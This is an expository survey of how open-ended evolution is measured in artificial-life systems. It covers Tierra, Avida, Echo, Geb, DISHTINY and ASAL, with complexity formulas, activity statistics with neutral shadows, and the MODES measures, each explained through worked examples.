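In his longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion steps, Ray gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, so that size alone was neither an advantage nor a penalty. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million steps. Long quiet periods and chaotic bursts of change followed, but Ray saw no lasting move to another range of sizes.

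Two populations evolved programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions and died soon afterwards. Ray suspected that copying errors were the cause. He had set the copying process to flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, an 80-instruction program has 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy on average, while a 1,000-instruction program has 0.4 to 1, so many of its offspring are defective. Ray kept the error rate constant as the programs grew, so this limit on size came from a setting and is not evidence that evolution had run out of possibilities.

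Whether novelty had slowed depends on what one counts. A run of 526 million steps produced 93 program lengths that each reached a population of at least five, and one of 2.56 billion steps produced 367. About five times the running time gave about four times as many lengths, so this count does not suggest a plateau. But a program of a new length may behave like an old one, and the count does not measure how long each type lasts, which activity statistics were later designed to capture. In *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (1999), the physicist Russell Standish noted that Tierra produces most of its diversity in the earliest stage of a run.

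### Measuring the complexity of a program

Christoph Adami helped design Avida, a successor to Tierra, and developed a measure of complexity that ignores junk instructions, which have no effect on what a program does. In *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* (2000), he and Nicolas Cerf define physical complexity as the information a genome holds about its environment. If an instruction matters for survival, selection removes programs in which it has changed, so that site looks the same throughout the population. Mutations accumulate at sites that do not matter.

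Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, measure the variability of site i by its entropy,

H(i) = −Σ_j p_j(i) log_D p_j(i),

where p_j(i) is the fraction of the population with instruction j at that site and D is the number of instructions in the language. The entropy is 0 if every program has the same instruction there and 1 if all instructions are equally common. For a genome of length ℓ, physical complexity is then approximately

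C = ℓ − Σ_i H(i).

The experimenter can also calculate H(i) from a single program by trying every instruction at every site. If N_i instructions at site i, including the original, leave the program working about as well as before, then H(i) = log_D N_i.

Suppose a language has four instructions, A, B, C and D, and a three-site program reads A, B, C. The first site must be A, the second can be B or C, and the third can be any of the four.

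| Site | Instructions that work | Entropy | Contribution to complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The program's complexity is 1.5 instructions, although it is three instructions long.

Standish's measure counts whole programs that behave identically. If N is the size of the language and ω(s, x) is the number of programs of length s that behave like program x, then

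C(x) = lim_{s→∞} [s log₂ N − log₂ ω(s, x)].

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out one program among all those of length s, and the second is the number of bits that make no difference. In the example, 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 of the 64 possible three-site programs work, so the complexity is 6 − 3 = 3 bits. Each instruction in this language holds two bits, so the two measures agree. Adding an idle fourth site would increase both terms by two bits and leave the complexity unchanged.

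The measures can disagree when one site can compensate for a change in another. Suppose the program has two extra sites, both currently D, and works as long as at least one of them stays D. Changing either site alone does no harm, so testing one site at a time scores both at zero bits. But only 7 of the 16 possible pairs work, so together the two sites add log₂(16/7), or about 1.2 bits. Testing single sites gives 3 bits for the five-site program, while counting equivalent programs gives 4.2.

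Another problem, according to *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), is that physical complexity can include information about features of the environment that do not affect fitness, such as a tendency for some mutations to occur more often than others.

### Complexity in Tierra

To apply his measure, Standish had to decide when two Tierran programs behave alike. Because the programs interact, he ran them against one another in pairs and treated programs with the same results as equivalent. This grouped the programs from a run of six billion steps into 26 types. He could not count every equivalent program, so he usually searched up to two mutations away from each type and sampled when there were too many possibilities. The calculation used nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines.

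Programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions within 1.4 billion steps but did not become more complex.

| Length | First appeared (million steps) | Complexity (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (Ray's ancestor) | 0 | 70.0 |
| 45 (a parasite) | 2 | 36.8 |
| 236 | 359 | 63.8 |
| 194 | 2,461 | 42.8 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34.3 |
| 38 | 5,104 | 26.2 |

The most complex program was the one Ray had written by hand. None of the nine types that first appeared after two billion steps had a complexity above 44, and the 397-instruction type was less complex than the early 45-instruction parasite. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that a different definition of behaviour would give different numbers.

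Standish then tested two possible causes. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, he made processor time proportional to length raised to a power between 0.9 and 1, so that short programs had a slight advantage or none, and set each run to last ten billion steps. With a power of 1, programs grew until a single one filled more than half the soup and had no room to reproduce. Powers of 0.95 and 0.96 gave the highest complexity. In the best run, a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million steps. Another that exceeded the ancestor appeared after 4.1 billion steps, and from then on only simple types arose. Adjusting the advantage of short programs therefore helped evolution produce programs more complex than Ray's ancestor, but did not keep complexity growing.

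The other suspected cause was the formula Tierra uses to generate random numbers, because a program without outside input cannot create more information than its code and starting data contain. Standish replaced the formula with a generator that draws on unpredictable physical events inside the computer. Complexity seemed slightly higher, but he thought the difference unlikely to be statistically significant. The limit was probably far away in any case, since the simulator's code contains far more information than the ancestor's complexity of about 350 bits.

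Standish also questioned whether individual programs were the right thing to measure. He argued that ecosystems on Earth have clearly become more complex over the past 540 million years, but that there is little clear evidence that individual organisms have. A Tierran community might likewise gain complexity through relationships among simple programs, but he had no good way to measure this. His results therefore show that the complexity of individual programs stalled, but not whether the complexity of the community did.

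### What Avida adds

Standish wrote that Tierra and Avida both produce a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". He repeats the usual explanation that the organisms quickly exhaust a simple environment. His own measurements cover only Tierra. In Avida, the experimenter can make the environment richer.

Charles Ofria, Adami and C. Titus Brown designed the first version of Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Each program has its own protected memory, which other programs cannot read or run, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot evolve. The programs occupy a grid, and each new copy replaces the program in a nearby cell. A program can gain extra processor time by reading in numbers, performing a logic operation on them and outputting the correct answer.

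Isolation makes measurement much easier because an experimenter can judge a program by running it alone. In one Avida experiment with genomes fixed at 100 instructions, Adami and colleagues compared the dominant program before and after a major innovation. Its estimated complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions in 203 generations. They argue that in a fixed environment, a large asexual population cannot lose complexity in the long run, because a mutation that destroys useful information lowers fitness and selection removes it. But this does not imply endless growth. Complexity in that experiment could not exceed 100 instructions, and they add that simple environments produce only simple genomes.

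### The evolution of EQU

The best-known Avida experiment shows how much what evolves depends on what the environment rewards. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied EQU ("equals"), an operation that compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five NANDs, more than any of the eight simpler operations that also earned rewards. Performing an operation that needs n NANDs multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ, so the easiest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32.

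Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform no logic, and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

| Operations that earned rewards | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler operation was essential, since EQU evolved in at least one population no matter which one or two of these operations Lenski and colleagues left unrewarded. When they rewarded none of the simpler operations, EQU never evolved, even though those populations went through more programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million).

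The simpler operations mattered because evolution reused their code. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced in most detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler operations. One mutation in this program's ancestry disabled NAND, a rewarded operation, and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

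The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, although it would have been a large improvement. This kind of stall comes from missing intermediate steps, and overcoming it by continuing the same search might take impractically long.

### Finite lists and long runs

The list of rewards also limits how much a program can gain from new operations. Performing all nine multiplies a program's speed by 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and there is no reward for any further operation. The dominant program at the end of the detailed case study had reached that point, so its descendants could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently. If the number of operations levels off at nine, the plateau is due to the experimenter's list.

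Wiser (2015), in *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments*, ran Avida with no rewarded operations, with nine and with 77. The two versions with rewards ran for 200,000 generations and the version without them for a million, while earlier studies had usually stopped before 15,000. Without rewards, programs compete only for space and can improve only by reproducing faster. Even so, their average fitness was still rising a little in the last third of the million generations, though in some populations it fell slightly.

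Plots of the early generations seemed to show plateaus, but in plots of the whole run the same stretches were part of a continuing rise. An unbounded curve fitted average fitness better than a bounded one in the runs with no operations and in those with 77. The bounded curve fitted better only in the runs with nine operations, as one would expect from a short list, and fitness kept increasing in those runs too.

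However, a fitness ceiling predicted from a fitted curve can be too low. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues (2018) evolved ten populations for 200,000 generations, rewarding 77 operations up to ten times each. For every population, a bounded curve fitted better than an unbounded one and predicted a maximum fitness. They then took the most common program from each population and started ten new runs from it, each lasting another 200,000 generations. Seventeen of the 100 new runs passed the maximum predicted for their original population, and these 17 came from five of the ten starting programs. One of the original populations had barely improved for more than 100,000 generations, and its predicted maximum was about 48 doublings of the original fitness. Six of the ten runs continued from it passed that maximum, and the best reached 73 doublings.

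The other 83 runs stayed below their predicted limits, but this doesn't show that the limits were real, because each was a prediction about unlimited time. No population had come close to exhausting the list of rewarded operations either. If each reward doubles a program's speed, 77 operations rewarded ten times each offer 770 doublings, and the fittest population in the second stage had gained about 75. Perhaps no single program could earn all 770, but the length of the list cannot explain why most of these populations had slowed.

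Rising fitness is also limited evidence of open-endedness. Wiser and colleagues argue that if fitness grows without bound, new and fitter genomes must keep appearing. But in the version with no rewarded operations, each new genome is only a slightly faster copier, much like the ever longer strings in the example from the York workshop. The later MODES measures therefore track novelty and complexity separately.

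Avida's protected memory removed the interactions that made Tierra interesting, but Luis Zaman later restored some of them by adding parasites. According to the International Society for Artificial Life's overview of Avida, a parasite can infect a host only if both perform the same operation, and it usually takes 80 per cent of the host's energy. A host can therefore escape by changing which operations it performs. Host populations became more diverse when parasites were present, and the hosts became more complex than expected from a simple arms race.

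## Echo, Geb and the fossil record: counting what persists

Many of the new programs that appear in a world like Tierra or Avida die out at once and make no difference, but a simple count includes them. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring how long things last instead, assuming that natural selection keeps what is useful. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard turned this idea into a test that works on both software and fossils.

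### Evolutionary activity statistics

The experimenter first chooses a kind of component to track, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of fossil species. Each component i has a counter, a_i(t), which rises by one in every time step that the component exists and reads zero once it has died out. Three statistics summarise the counters:

- diversity, the number of components present: D(t) = #{i : a_i(t) > 0};
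- mean cumulative activity: Ā(t) = (1/D(t)) Σ_i a_i(t);
- new activity: A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) Σ a_i(t), where the sum includes only components with a₀ ≤ a_i(t) ≤ a₁.

The band from a₀ to a₁ picks out components that have lasted just long enough to suggest that they are useful.

Suppose a system has three components with counters of 5, 3 and 1. Its diversity is 3, its total activity is 9 and its mean activity is 9/3 = 3. If the band runs from 2 to 4, only the second component's counter falls inside it, so new activity is 3/3 = 1. If all three components survive another step and nothing new appears, the counters become 6, 4 and 2, and the mean rises to 4. The mean would keep rising by one per step as long as the set of components stayed the same. A growing mean therefore doesn't show innovation by itself, and the test also requires new activity to stay above zero.

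### The neutral shadow

Some components last a long time by luck. To measure how much luck contributes, Bedau and colleagues ran a neutral shadow alongside the real system, a population of nominal creatures that have a genotype but no location, food or opponents. Whenever a real creature is born, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same chance of mutation. Whenever a real creature dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. Because these choices are random, a genotype's survival in the shadow cannot depend on how well adapted it is.

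Persistence counts as adaptive only when it exceeds the shadow's. If the mean activity is 3 in both the real system and the shadow, the difference is zero, and there is no evidence that selection preserved anything. The shadow also determines where to put the band for new activity. Low counters are relatively more common in the shadow and high ones in the real system, so some value in between is equally common in both. In one run of five million steps, that value was about 210,000, and the band around it ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

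### Three classes of evolution

Bedau and colleagues found that every system they examined for long enough, and compared with a suitable shadow, fell into one of three classes.

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

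In class 3 the total activity grows without limit because it equals diversity multiplied by mean activity, and diversity keeps growing.

A statistic f(t) counts as unbounded here only if its highest value so far, divided by t, does not approach zero as t goes to infinity, so it must grow at least in proportion to time. A diversity that grew with the square root or the logarithm of time would eventually pass any given number, but it would still count as bounded. This definition is as strict about slowdowns as Zhu and Van Roy's, and much stricter than that of Hughes and colleagues.

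### Echo

John Holland designed Echo to show how natural selection could create complex structures. The world's resources are letters. Each agent's chromosome is made of the same letters, so an agent has to collect enough of them before it can copy itself. Agents fight, trade or mate when a hidden condition in one matches a visible tag on another. The matching rules allow relationships like those in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent's fitness depends on which other agents are around. Agents also lose letters to a tax.

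Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the probability of interaction and the tax across their whole workable range. With almost no mutation, a single genotype filled the world and its counter climbed steadily, but it climbed equally in the shadow, so the difference was zero. With a mutation rate near 1, almost every child differed from its parent, and no genotype lasted long enough to show an adaptive advantage. Moderate mutation rates with little interaction and a low tax also gave class 1. When the probability of interaction was at least 0.5 and the tax was between 0.15 and 0.4, new and mean activity were well above the shadow's, which put Echo in class 2. Diversity stayed bounded at every setting, so Echo never reached class 3.

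The set-up made this last result hard to avoid. The worlds had only one site, which received a fixed supply of letters and could store only so many. This limited the number of agents, and there cannot be more genotypes than agents. Channon points out in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) that diversity has a ceiling in every artificial world because computer memory is finite, and in nature because the number of atoms is finite. Calling diversity in the biosphere unbounded means that it has not reached its ceiling yet. Enlarging Echo's world to see whether diversity rose would have been more informative.

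### The fossil record as a benchmark

For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two catalogues of fossil families. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Both give the geological periods in which each family first and last appears, so a family's counter is its age in millions of years. The analysis covers the Phanerozoic, which began with the Cambrian, because earlier fossils are scarce. Diversity rose over the whole span despite sharp falls at mass extinctions, such as the end-Permian one. New families kept appearing, and the mean age of the families stayed bounded. Bedau and colleagues therefore put the biosphere in class 3 and concluded that Echo lacks the unbounded growth in adaptive activity seen in the fossil record.

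The fossil data are grouped by family, which is a coarse unit, but studies of the record suggest that they are good evidence of major patterns lasting from about five million to tens of millions of years. Bedau and colleagues would have preferred to study species, but the data for species are much less complete.

The data are weaker evidence about the size of the rise. Palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, a bias called the "pull of the present". This bias exaggerates the growth of diversity, the only statistic that separates class 3 from class 2. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left a more rigorous check to later work.

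The fossils also have no neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues argued that none was needed, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving any fossils. This is a plausible reason to think fossil families were reasonably well adapted, but it does not show that adaptation caused their number to grow. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built a model in which organisms spread into empty squares of a grid and mutate, with no selection. Its diversity kept rising until he stopped the run with half the grid full.

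The comparison also uses genotypes for Echo but families for the fossil record. Bedau and colleagues accept that one system can belong to different classes at different levels of analysis, so some of the contrast might come from the choice of level. The fossil record also can't show what will happen next. Maley suspects that life is still in a growth phase, because most of the sunlight reaching the Earth goes unused, but he also cites evidence that some groups of organisms have already reached a plateau in diversity.

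Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3, and they ranked building one among the field's highest priorities. Russell Standish found the same limit in Ecolab, his mathematical model of an evolving ecology, and could partly explain it. In *Diversity Evolution* (2002), he reports that the more species Ecolab contains, the fewer connections between them it can sustain. Above a critical level it soon loses species, so diversity could grow without limit only if some process kept pruning the food web.

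### Geb

The main counterexample to the idea that all such systems plateau is Geb, Alastair Channon's world of competing neural networks. The world is a 20 by 20 grid, with room for one agent in each square. An agent's genome contains rules for growing a neural network, which continues to develop during the agent's life. The network can make the agent turn left or right, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. Its inputs come from the outputs of nearby agents' networks. Geb has no fitness function and no food, so agents succeed or fail only through what they do to one another.

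Every run starts with genomes of a single bit. The first species to dominate has always been one whose agents turn in circles while trying to fight and mate. The output of each agent's network stimulates its neighbours' networks, which keeps the group spinning, and an attacker needs good timing to get near. Channon also found "rebels" whose networks respond to the signals that the circling agents use to stimulate one another. A rebel turns towards a circling agent, holds its direction, and tries to kill the agent and reproduce. Further species seemed to follow, but most of the later networks were too complicated for him to understand, so he used activity statistics instead.

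In 2001, Channon first reported that Geb passed the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) gives a fuller account. The components are, roughly, the genes that an agent uses to build its network. In a typical run of six million steps, with more than 580 million births, total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded, as Channon had expected in such a small world.

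Geb therefore passed in a different way from the biosphere. Channon divided class 3 into 3a (diversity grows without limit), 3b (mean activity does) and 3c (both do). The fossil record is in 3a because the number of families keeps growing. He placed Geb in 3b because its genes kept getting older while new ones kept proving useful. He compared these old genes to those humans still share with mice, flies and plants.

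### A stricter shadow

Channon found two faults in the test after his system, Geb, had passed it. First, the shadow population drifts. After millions of steps of random selection, it has little in common with the real one, so it no longer shows what chance would do to the real population's current genes. Second, a single very old component can dominate the mean. If the counters in the earlier example were 500, 3 and 1, the mean would be 168, but the median would still be 3.

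He therefore used the median as well as the mean, and he reset the shadow every 1,000 steps to an exact copy of the real population. Between resets the real population evolves normally and the copy undergoes random selection. At the end of each interval, a component's adjusted counter changes by

Δ_i = R_i − S_i,

where R_i is 1 if the component is present in the real population and 0 if not, and S_i is the same for the shadow. The counter rises if the component survived only under real selection, falls if it survived only under random selection, and otherwise stays the same.

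The counter for a gene that doesn't affect survival is as likely to fall as to rise, so the lowest counter in a run indicates how far chance can move such a counter in either direction. No counter fell as low as −30 in any of Channon's 20 runs, so he treated a gene as adaptive once its counter reached 30.

In 15 of the runs, median activity kept growing and new activity stayed positive, so Geb still fell into class 3b. Three other runs came close to extinction, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time. The successful runs lasted only millions of steps, but "unbounded" is defined over unlimited time. He concluded only that there was "reason to believe" that Geb exhibits unbounded evolution.

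Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to make the test give a false positive by applying it to deliberately unlifelike systems, including populations that drifted at random and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None passed, and Stout and Spector thought the adjusted counters were particularly important for preventing spurious results. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), adds that filtering out short-lived lineages, as the later MODES measures do, is not enough, because some lineages persist for reasons unrelated to adaptation. By his account, Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the stricter test.

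In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) studied a world in which agents move around a grid and eat one another. They tracked the values of inherited traits, such as a speed of 3, through 20 runs of two million steps each. Before they subtracted the shadow's activity, total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. Afterwards, total and median activity were bounded in every run and tended to fall below zero, and new activity was mostly nil. They classified the curves by eye and suggested using a more systematic method.

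### Complexity in larger worlds

Genes can persist without building complex agents. Channon's 2019 paper measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in building its network, and asked what limits the complexity of the most complex agent in the population. David Ackley had suggested raising a system's physical limits, so Channon used worlds 10, 20, 40 and 80 squares long and allowed each agent at most 20, 40, 80 or 160 neurons. He ran every combination 20 times and averaged the maximum complexity between steps two million and three million.

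Raising either limit alone helped less and less, and complexity appeared to approach a ceiling. When he raised both together, complexity grew with the logarithm of their size. If L is the length of the world and M is the maximum number of neurons, the formula he fitted simplifies to

C ≈ a + b ln(LM/(L + M)),

where the constants a and b come from the data. With L and M both at 20, the fraction LM/(L + M) is 10. Raising M to 160 increases the fraction to 17.8, but no value of M can take it past 20. Doubling both L and M doubles the fraction, which adds b ln 2 to the complexity every time. (When Channon enlarged only the world, a slightly different curve fitted closely, and it levelled off too.)

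The need to raise both limits helps to rule out two less interesting explanations for the growth in complexity. Raising the neuron limit alone should have kept complexity growing if larger networks were merely accumulating useless genes, and enlarging the world alone should have done so if larger populations merely offered more chances of finding an unusually complex agent.

However, the evidence for logarithmic growth covers a narrow range of sizes. Channon fitted each line to only three or four sizes, the largest at most eight times the smallest. Over that range, it is hard to tell a logarithm from a curve that flattens out later. Channon therefore claims only that complexity is scalable "to the extent evaluated so far".

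Even if the relationship holds, ten more doublings would require room for about a million times as many agents. Channon thinks that logarithmic growth could still produce more complex behaviour than any artificial-life system has shown, but that matching nature's complexity in a feasible time will almost certainly require faster growth.

The result also changes what "unbounded" means for Geb. In a world of fixed size, the number of genes an agent can use is limited, and only the persistence of genes seems to keep growing. Complexity rises further only if the experimenter provides a larger world and larger brains. Channon argues that the remaining limits are time and computer memory, so he moves Geb from class 3b to 3c.

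### What the counters miss

A system's classification depends on which components are tracked. Channon rejected whole genotypes as components because many mutations in Geb have no effect on the agent, yet each would start a new counter at zero. He first tracked complete growth rules, then left out the parts of each rule that could most easily change without effect. These choices are sensible, but others could put Geb in a different class. De Pinho and Sinapayen say that their simulation might pass if they tracked individuals or species.

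Experimenters also have to choose the components in advance, the problem Ackley raised at York. Bedau and colleagues hoped that a major innovation at one level would usually leave a trace at others. They expected the origin of multicellular life, for example, to produce a burst of activity in statistics on cell types. Even then, the statistics might show only that something had happened, without identifying the new organisms.

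Persistence can also be a poor sign of usefulness. In one of Maley's models, parasites evolve to match their hosts and the hosts evolve to escape. A mutation that helps a parasite spread puts pressure on the hosts to counter it, so it soon stops being useful. Mean activity was lower than in the neutral shadow, even though selection was driving the turnover. This measure can therefore miss adaptation in an intense arms race, because useful mutations don't last long. Maley proposed looking instead for components that multiply faster than any in the shadow.

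The opposite error is to find unbounded activity in a system with no visible gain in complexity. In another of Maley's models, parasites with 32-bit genomes compete to match a fixed pattern in each square of a grid. Diversity and mean activity rose throughout the run and new activity stayed positive, which Maley counted as unbounded evolutionary activity. He added that nobody would be satisfied with it as an open-ended system, partly because its products would never surprise anyone. Channon rejects even that classification, because new activity was lower than in the shadow and Maley examined only the initial period of growth. Maley had acknowledged the lower new activity but expected the model to overtake its shadow if growth continued.

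Geb is a much better candidate, but its agents are hard to interpret. Channon has identified following, fighting, fleeing and mimicking, but has found most of the later behaviour impossible to recognise in practice. The statistics indicate that new genes keep proving useful, but not what the agents do with them. In 2019 he acknowledged that no artificial-life system had yet produced a long sequence of new behaviours that an observer could see.

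## MODES: separate measures of change, novelty, complexity and diversity

Activity statistics combine several properties in one classification. They also need a neutral shadow, which is hard to build because the programmer must find and randomise every event in which selection acts. In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues proposed measuring change, novelty, complexity and diversity separately. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems. They regard open-endedness as a matter of degree, so they designed the toolbox mainly to compare systems, or versions of one system.

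### The persistence filter

A plain count of new genomes includes short-lived mutants, so it partly measures the mutation rate. To exclude them, the experimenter gives every organism in one generation its own label, which its descendants inherit. After t more generations, the experimenter calculates the four measures using only the original organisms whose labels survive. The results for any generation are therefore delayed by t generations.

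The value of t determines what the filter removes. Harmful mutants usually die out within a few generations, so a short filter removes them. Mutants that are no better or worse than their neighbours can last much longer by luck. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations, and sometimes far longer, for all organisms to descend from a single member of the starting generation. Selection shortens this time. In Avida, Dolson and colleagues found that a filter as long as the population size (500 generations for 500 organisms) worked well enough.

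Some lineages still get through by chance, the weakness Channon later pointed out. Dolson and colleagues mostly see this as an advantage, because random drift is part of evolution. But it means a small positive novelty score does not prove adaptation.

"The MODES Toolbox" also recommends ignoring parts of the genome that have no effect. To find them, the experimenter replaces each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counts the site as informative if fitness falls. Genomes with the same informative instructions count as a single component. Like other tests of single sites, this test can make a fragile genome appear more complex than a robust one.

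### The four measures

Let F be the set of components that pass the filter in the current snapshot, F′ the set from the previous snapshot, and S the set of all components that passed in any earlier snapshot. The measures are:

- change: the number of components in F that are not in F′;
- novelty: the number of components in F that are not in S;
- complexity: the largest number of informative sites in any component in F;
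- ecology: −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is component c's share of the organisms that passed.

Ecology is a measure of diversity. It is higher when there are more components and when their shares are more equal.

Suppose an experimenter takes two snapshots, t generations apart, and writes each component as a string of its informative instructions. The table shows how many organisms pass the filter.

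| Component | First snapshot | Second snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 0 |
| ABC | 2 | 2 |
| ABCD | 0 | 1 |
| AE | 0 | 1 |

AE had also passed the filter long before the first snapshot, then died out and evolved again. Change in the second snapshot is 2, because ABCD and AE are absent from the first. Novelty is only 1, because AE had passed the filter before. Complexity rises from 3 to 4. Ecology rises from 1 bit (two equal shares) to 1.5 bits (shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter).

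Suppose the second snapshot also contained a mutant, ABCDE, whose descendants died out within t generations. Without the filter, this mutant would have raised novelty to 2 and complexity to 5.

### Tests on NK landscapes and Avida

Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on two systems they already understood well. The simpler was the NK landscape, in which a genome is a row of N bits. Each bit makes a randomly chosen contribution to fitness that depends on its own value and the values of the next K bits. A larger K gives a more rugged landscape, with more peaks.

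The baseline had 20-bit genomes, a K of 3 and 200 organisms. Each of eight other versions changed one feature: a K of 10, 100-bit genomes, a lower or higher mutation rate, a smaller or larger population, two landscapes that alternated every 500 generations, or fitness sharing, which penalises organisms for resembling others.

In the baseline, change fell close to zero, and novelty had stopped by the end in all but one run. Only the high mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end, though less than it had earlier. Fitness sharing kept change high without increasing novelty, so those populations were probably returning to earlier genomes. Fitness sharing was also the only version that reliably produced diversity.

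In most versions, complexity rose to its maximum, the length of the genome. Reaching this maximum is weak evidence that the organisms were very fit, because on any fitness peak, high or low, changing any bit lowers fitness, so every bit counts as informative.

The MODES paper compared two Avida environments, one with no rewarded operations and one that rewarded nine logic operations. It used populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, with 30 runs for each combination of environment and population size.

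| Measure | NK baseline | Avida, no rewards | Avida, nine operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Close to zero | Low, falling slightly | Somewhat higher |
| Novelty | Stopped in nearly all runs | Declined slowly | Declined slowly |
| Complexity | Levelled off at 20 | Rose, fell, then levelled off | Still rising |
| Ecology | About zero | Low | Low |

In the environment without rewards, the pressure to copy efficiently probably explains why complexity fell after its early rise. With nine rewarded operations, complexity was still rising while novelty declined, so an experimenter who tracked only one measure would have misjudged the system. But the short list of rewards limits how far complexity can rise.

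The measures can also show which features of a system matter. Lisa Soros used an early version on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a place matching their colours before they can reproduce. She removed three features in turn: this minimal criterion for reproduction, the way new individuals create new opportunities to meet it, and the individuals' control over how they interact with the world. According to Dolson and colleagues, she found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depend on all three.

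### Ten body forms in DISHTINY

Complexity and diversity cannot keep growing without new components, but the measures need not rise together. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) followed one population in DISHTINY, a world where digital cells can evolve to live in groups. The cells occupy a grid, collect a resource and use it to reproduce. A new cell can join its parent's group or start another, and cells collect more in larger groups, up to 12 members. Each cell runs an evolved program that controls when it reproduces, what it shares and which messages it sends to its neighbours.

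The researchers evolved 40 populations for 101 three-hour periods and chose one whose groups had an unusual, asymmetrical shape. From each period they took the most common genome in the strain they were following. To measure adaptation, they ran 20 competitions between this genome and the strain's population from the previous period. To measure complexity, they counted the instructions that contributed to fitness, much as in MODES. They also counted the sensor readings, outputs and messages that the cells used to their advantage. They judged novelty by watching videos of the groups and sorting the groups into ten body forms.

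Of the 100 comparisons, 57 showed a gain in fitness, 23 showed no clear difference and 20 showed a loss. Four of the genomes that lost to their predecessors beat them when the researchers added a second strain that had evolved alongside the first.

Body form, complexity and fitness often changed separately. When one new form first appeared, it was less fit than its predecessors in every test. Between periods 11 and 12, the number of useful instructions rose from 11 to 27, but the form didn't change. Another form had fewer than 10 useful instructions, down from more than 30, yet an example from period 77 was fitter than its predecessors in every test.

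Even the two measures of complexity moved in opposite directions between periods 14 and 15. The genome from period 14 had 43 useful instructions and 6 useful interactions, while the one from period 15 had 31 and 17. The second genome probably did not descend from the first, so the lower instruction count does not show that a lineage lost instructions.

The number of useful instructions peaked at 48 around period 39, then levelled off and declined. This apparent plateau may be partly due to the measurement, because the simulation slowed by about 77 per cent over the experiment. Later competitions ran for the same time but covered fewer steps, so they could miss small differences in fitness. Moreno and colleagues picked this population for its unusual shape, so their study shows that novelty, complexity and adaptation can diverge, but not how often they do.

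### A vision-language model as the observer

MODES works best with genomes, lineages and a way to test fitness, and many artificial worlds lack at least one of these. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL, a method that instead scores a world by its appearance. ASAL uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet, to convert images into lists of numbers called embeddings. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings.

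If z_T is the embedding of the frame at time T, the open-endedness score is

E_T[max_{T′<T} ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩],

where ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ is the similarity of two frames and E_T is the average over time. For each frame, the formula finds the most similar earlier frame. A lower score means more novelty.

Suppose the second frame of a video has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, and the third has similarities of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. The score averages each frame's highest similarity to any earlier frame, so it is the average of 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.75. If the third frame were identical to the first, its highest similarity would be 1 and the score would be 0.9. Repetition raises the score, which counts against a world, as repetition also does in the MODES measure of novelty. The score does not test learnability, because CLIP learns nothing from the video.

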